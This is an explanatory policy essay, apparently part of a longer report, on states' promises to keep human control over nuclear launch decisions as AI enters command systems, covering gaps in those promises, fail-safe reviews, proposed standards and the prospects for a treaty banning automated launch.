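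The difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop matters most if an attack kills that person. Weapons that need the person's approval then don't fire, while weapons that fire unless the person stops them do. The original Soviet plan for Perimeter, which would have launched unless somebody sent a stop order, put a human on the loop. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore favours negative control, and is hardest to keep for a government that fears decapitation.

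The American promise began as a minor addition to a policy review. Chris McGuire, a former US official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested it at the White House in mid-2021, after a national commission on AI recommended something similar. Defence officials found it strange because they could not see why anyone would let AI decide. Pranay Vaddi, who later ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, says the United States then spent a couple of years seeking a similar statement from China.

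| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defence act | AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
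| November 2025 | China | People must take "the ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons under human control |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | United States | Keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |

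The first text was a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Russian statements of 2026 come from national reports to the next conference, and France's report also cited the 2022 commitment. Pakistan has also endorsed the principle. The factsheet includes no statement from Israel or North Korea.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists China, France, Britain and the United States as having made commitments, but not Russia. In its later statement, Russia partly fills that gap and adds that its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. But the statement describes current practice and doesn't explicitly rule out automatic launch in future.

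China's position also changed. In May 2024, a US State Department official publicly asked Russia and China to match the Western promise, according to Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control*. That September, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text on human control of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China did not. Two months later, Xi and Biden made their statement in Lima, and an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

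Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither the US nor China had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). So Biden and Xi's statement probably didn't change any existing plans. Vaddi considers it a diplomatic success that both governments' accounts included the same sentence, but says he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

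The Trump administration's talks with China have produced less in writing about nuclear launch. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September. The list includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing about who controls a nuclear launch.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a broader understanding on television. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nuclear use would surely count as a major operation. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the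 understanding would work. Unless they publish an agreed text, either government can later say that it promised less.

### What the promises leave open

The promises cover different parts of the process that leads to a launch. The table shows how three of the texts, read in their ordinary sense, apply to four possible systems.

| System | Biden–Xi statement | 2022 joint paper | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
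| AI detects an attack and launches with no further human action | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Forbidden | Contrary to the policy |
| AI alone chooses which warning data officers see | Allowed | Forbidden if that choice is critical | Allowed |
| The president approves a plan, then weapons choose their own targets | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| The president approves whatever the AI recommends | Allowed | Allowed, if people also took part in informing the president | Allowed |

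The exception in the first row could make the rule ineffective. A government could describe even the automatic mode of the American dead hand proposed by Lowther and McGiffin as human control, because the president would have chosen every response in advance.

The third row comes from Vaddi's example. A president might approve an option to destroy another country's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find their own targets. No American nuclear weapon works this way now, but Vaddi thinks people may see advantages in it within 30 years. McGuire is confident only that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He expects leaders to delegate many decisions after that, some of them perhaps to AI.

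Governments can understand the same terms differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that some states may equate human control with a human in the loop and others with a human on the loop. In China, NC3 refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. A promise about "AI in NC3" could therefore apply to much more equipment in the United States than in China.

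Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off. That lets China support a ban that wouldn't cover most of the autonomous weapons a military might want. If a nuclear agreement used the same definition, it would allow a launch system with an off switch even if nobody had time to use the switch.

A person can also satisfy all these promises by approving a machine's advice without judging it, and automation bias makes this a real risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has sped events up so much that leaders cannot keep up without it.

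Shanahan (2026) argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the greatest danger may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, rather than from AI with the authority to launch. Much of that influence would come from ordinary intelligence and planning systems outside the nuclear forces. The phrase "critical to informing" in the 2022 paper might cover some of these systems, but the Biden–Xi statement covers none.

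Finally, the promises require people to make the decision, but they don't specify how many. Kim Jong Un's sole authority is consistent with human control, and so is a US president's. Keeping machines out of the decision removes some dangers, but it doesn't divide power among people, so one person can still be a single point of control.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can check its own arrangements without waiting for an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants every nuclear state to hold fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically look for ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could cause a launch. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can adequately test a system before using it. Reviewers would also need a rare combination of skills, since most people who build advanced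 AI do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand AI.

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome called for such reviews. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask whether anyone could corrupt the data or the AI's output, whether it is clear who is responsible for each step, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. States would repeat the reviews as the technology changed.

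Such reviews could find real faults. In 1961, an engineer who traced each of Strategic Air Command's back-up lines would have found the place in Colorado where they met. Reviewers could look for similar shared weaknesses in AI, such as two warning systems that use the same model. They could also insert wrong recommendations into exercises and count how often officers reject them, to see whether the officers were checking them. They would have to keep the exercise data out of the live warning displays to avoid repeating the false alarm of 1979.

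The main limitation of these reviews is secrecy. A rival can learn little from a review whose results it never sees, and a government can ignore unwelcome findings. But a state that fixes a hidden fault makes everyone safer, even rivals that don't know about the fix. Reviews are therefore the most practical of the current proposals, even if they do little to build trust.

### Standards that would make control real

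The European Leadership Network also proposes minimum conditions for human control. Decision-makers must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. These conditions are more useful than another statement of principle because governments can use exercises to check whether officials meet them. Time is the hardest to provide. In Blair's timeline the president has about six minutes, hardly enough to question a complicated assessment. A state that took this condition seriously would therefore have to rely less on launch on warning.

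Su and colleagues recommend that states specify which actions must stay under human oversight, and support this with safety standards and reliability tests. They also suggest that nuclear states tell one another which features of AI systems they would find destabilising. This would be easier than disclosing their own systems and might reveal shared fears.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers that would keep AI from taking actions that lead towards nuclear use. A firebreak between an intelligence model and the launch network would stop the model from sending orders, but one inside the launch network could also stop a proper order, which would make whoever controlled it a single point of control.

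Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. Governments might accept general reports, since they already publish statements of nuclear policy. Foreign auditors are much less likely to get access, because a detailed account of a warning system's weaknesses would help an attacker. Domestic auditors with security clearances could see more, but other countries would trust their reassurances less.

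### A binding ban

Several proposals go further and call for a treaty. The Rome Declaration asks states to prohibit "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control and launch systems". Any government could sign this and still claim that its own use of AI was careful. A ban on all AI in these systems would be clearer, but it would also rule out programs that find faulty circuits or expose false alarms. McGuire says it is "profoundly wrong" to read the American promise as such a ban, because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in warning systems.

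Schwartz and Horowitz propose a narrower agreement that would ban only automated launch. They want more nuclear states to join and each to write the ban into domestic law. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania that Horowitz directs, notes that governments have readily disavowed launch by algorithm but have not formally renounced it.

Schwartz and Horowitz concede that compliance may be impossible to verify. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, for example, the same equipment would have a manual and an automatic mode, so inspectors who watched it run manually wouldn't learn whether someone could switch it to automatic in a crisis. Satellites that can count missile silos can't inspect the software.

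A ban could still work fairly well against governments that use automation to frighten an opponent into backing down. Such a government has to tell the opponent about its automated system, and under a treaty that would mean announcing a violation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that other states could promise in advance to respond with economic sanctions. The treaty would be weakest against a government that automated retaliation only as insurance against decapitation, since it would have less reason to reveal the system. Better protection for leaders and communications would more reliably reduce the temptation to automate for that reason.

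Diplomatic conditions are poor. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and Kimball complains that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. Perry World House is somewhat more hopeful about an agreement on AI. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that negotiators could borrow from testing standards companies have already published.

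Smaller steps could come first. The European Leadership Network recommends regular tests of crisis hotlines, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and procedures for reporting AI incidents. The United States and China could report such incidents through the channel they agreed to establish in September. If an AI system malfunctioned during a crisis, a quick explanation might stop the other side from treating the fault as an attack, although that side would have to consider whether the explanation was a lie.

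The wording of a ban would also have to satisfy Russia. In a 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, saying they have no clear legal definition. Negotiators could avoid the term by requiring a person to order every nuclear launch. The order would have to come after the attack had begun or, for first use, after the crisis had arisen. This rule would prohibit Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, because the president would make the choice before the attack began. It would permit Perimeter if the officers in the bunker really make the final decision, in which case Russia could accept the ban without dismantling the system.
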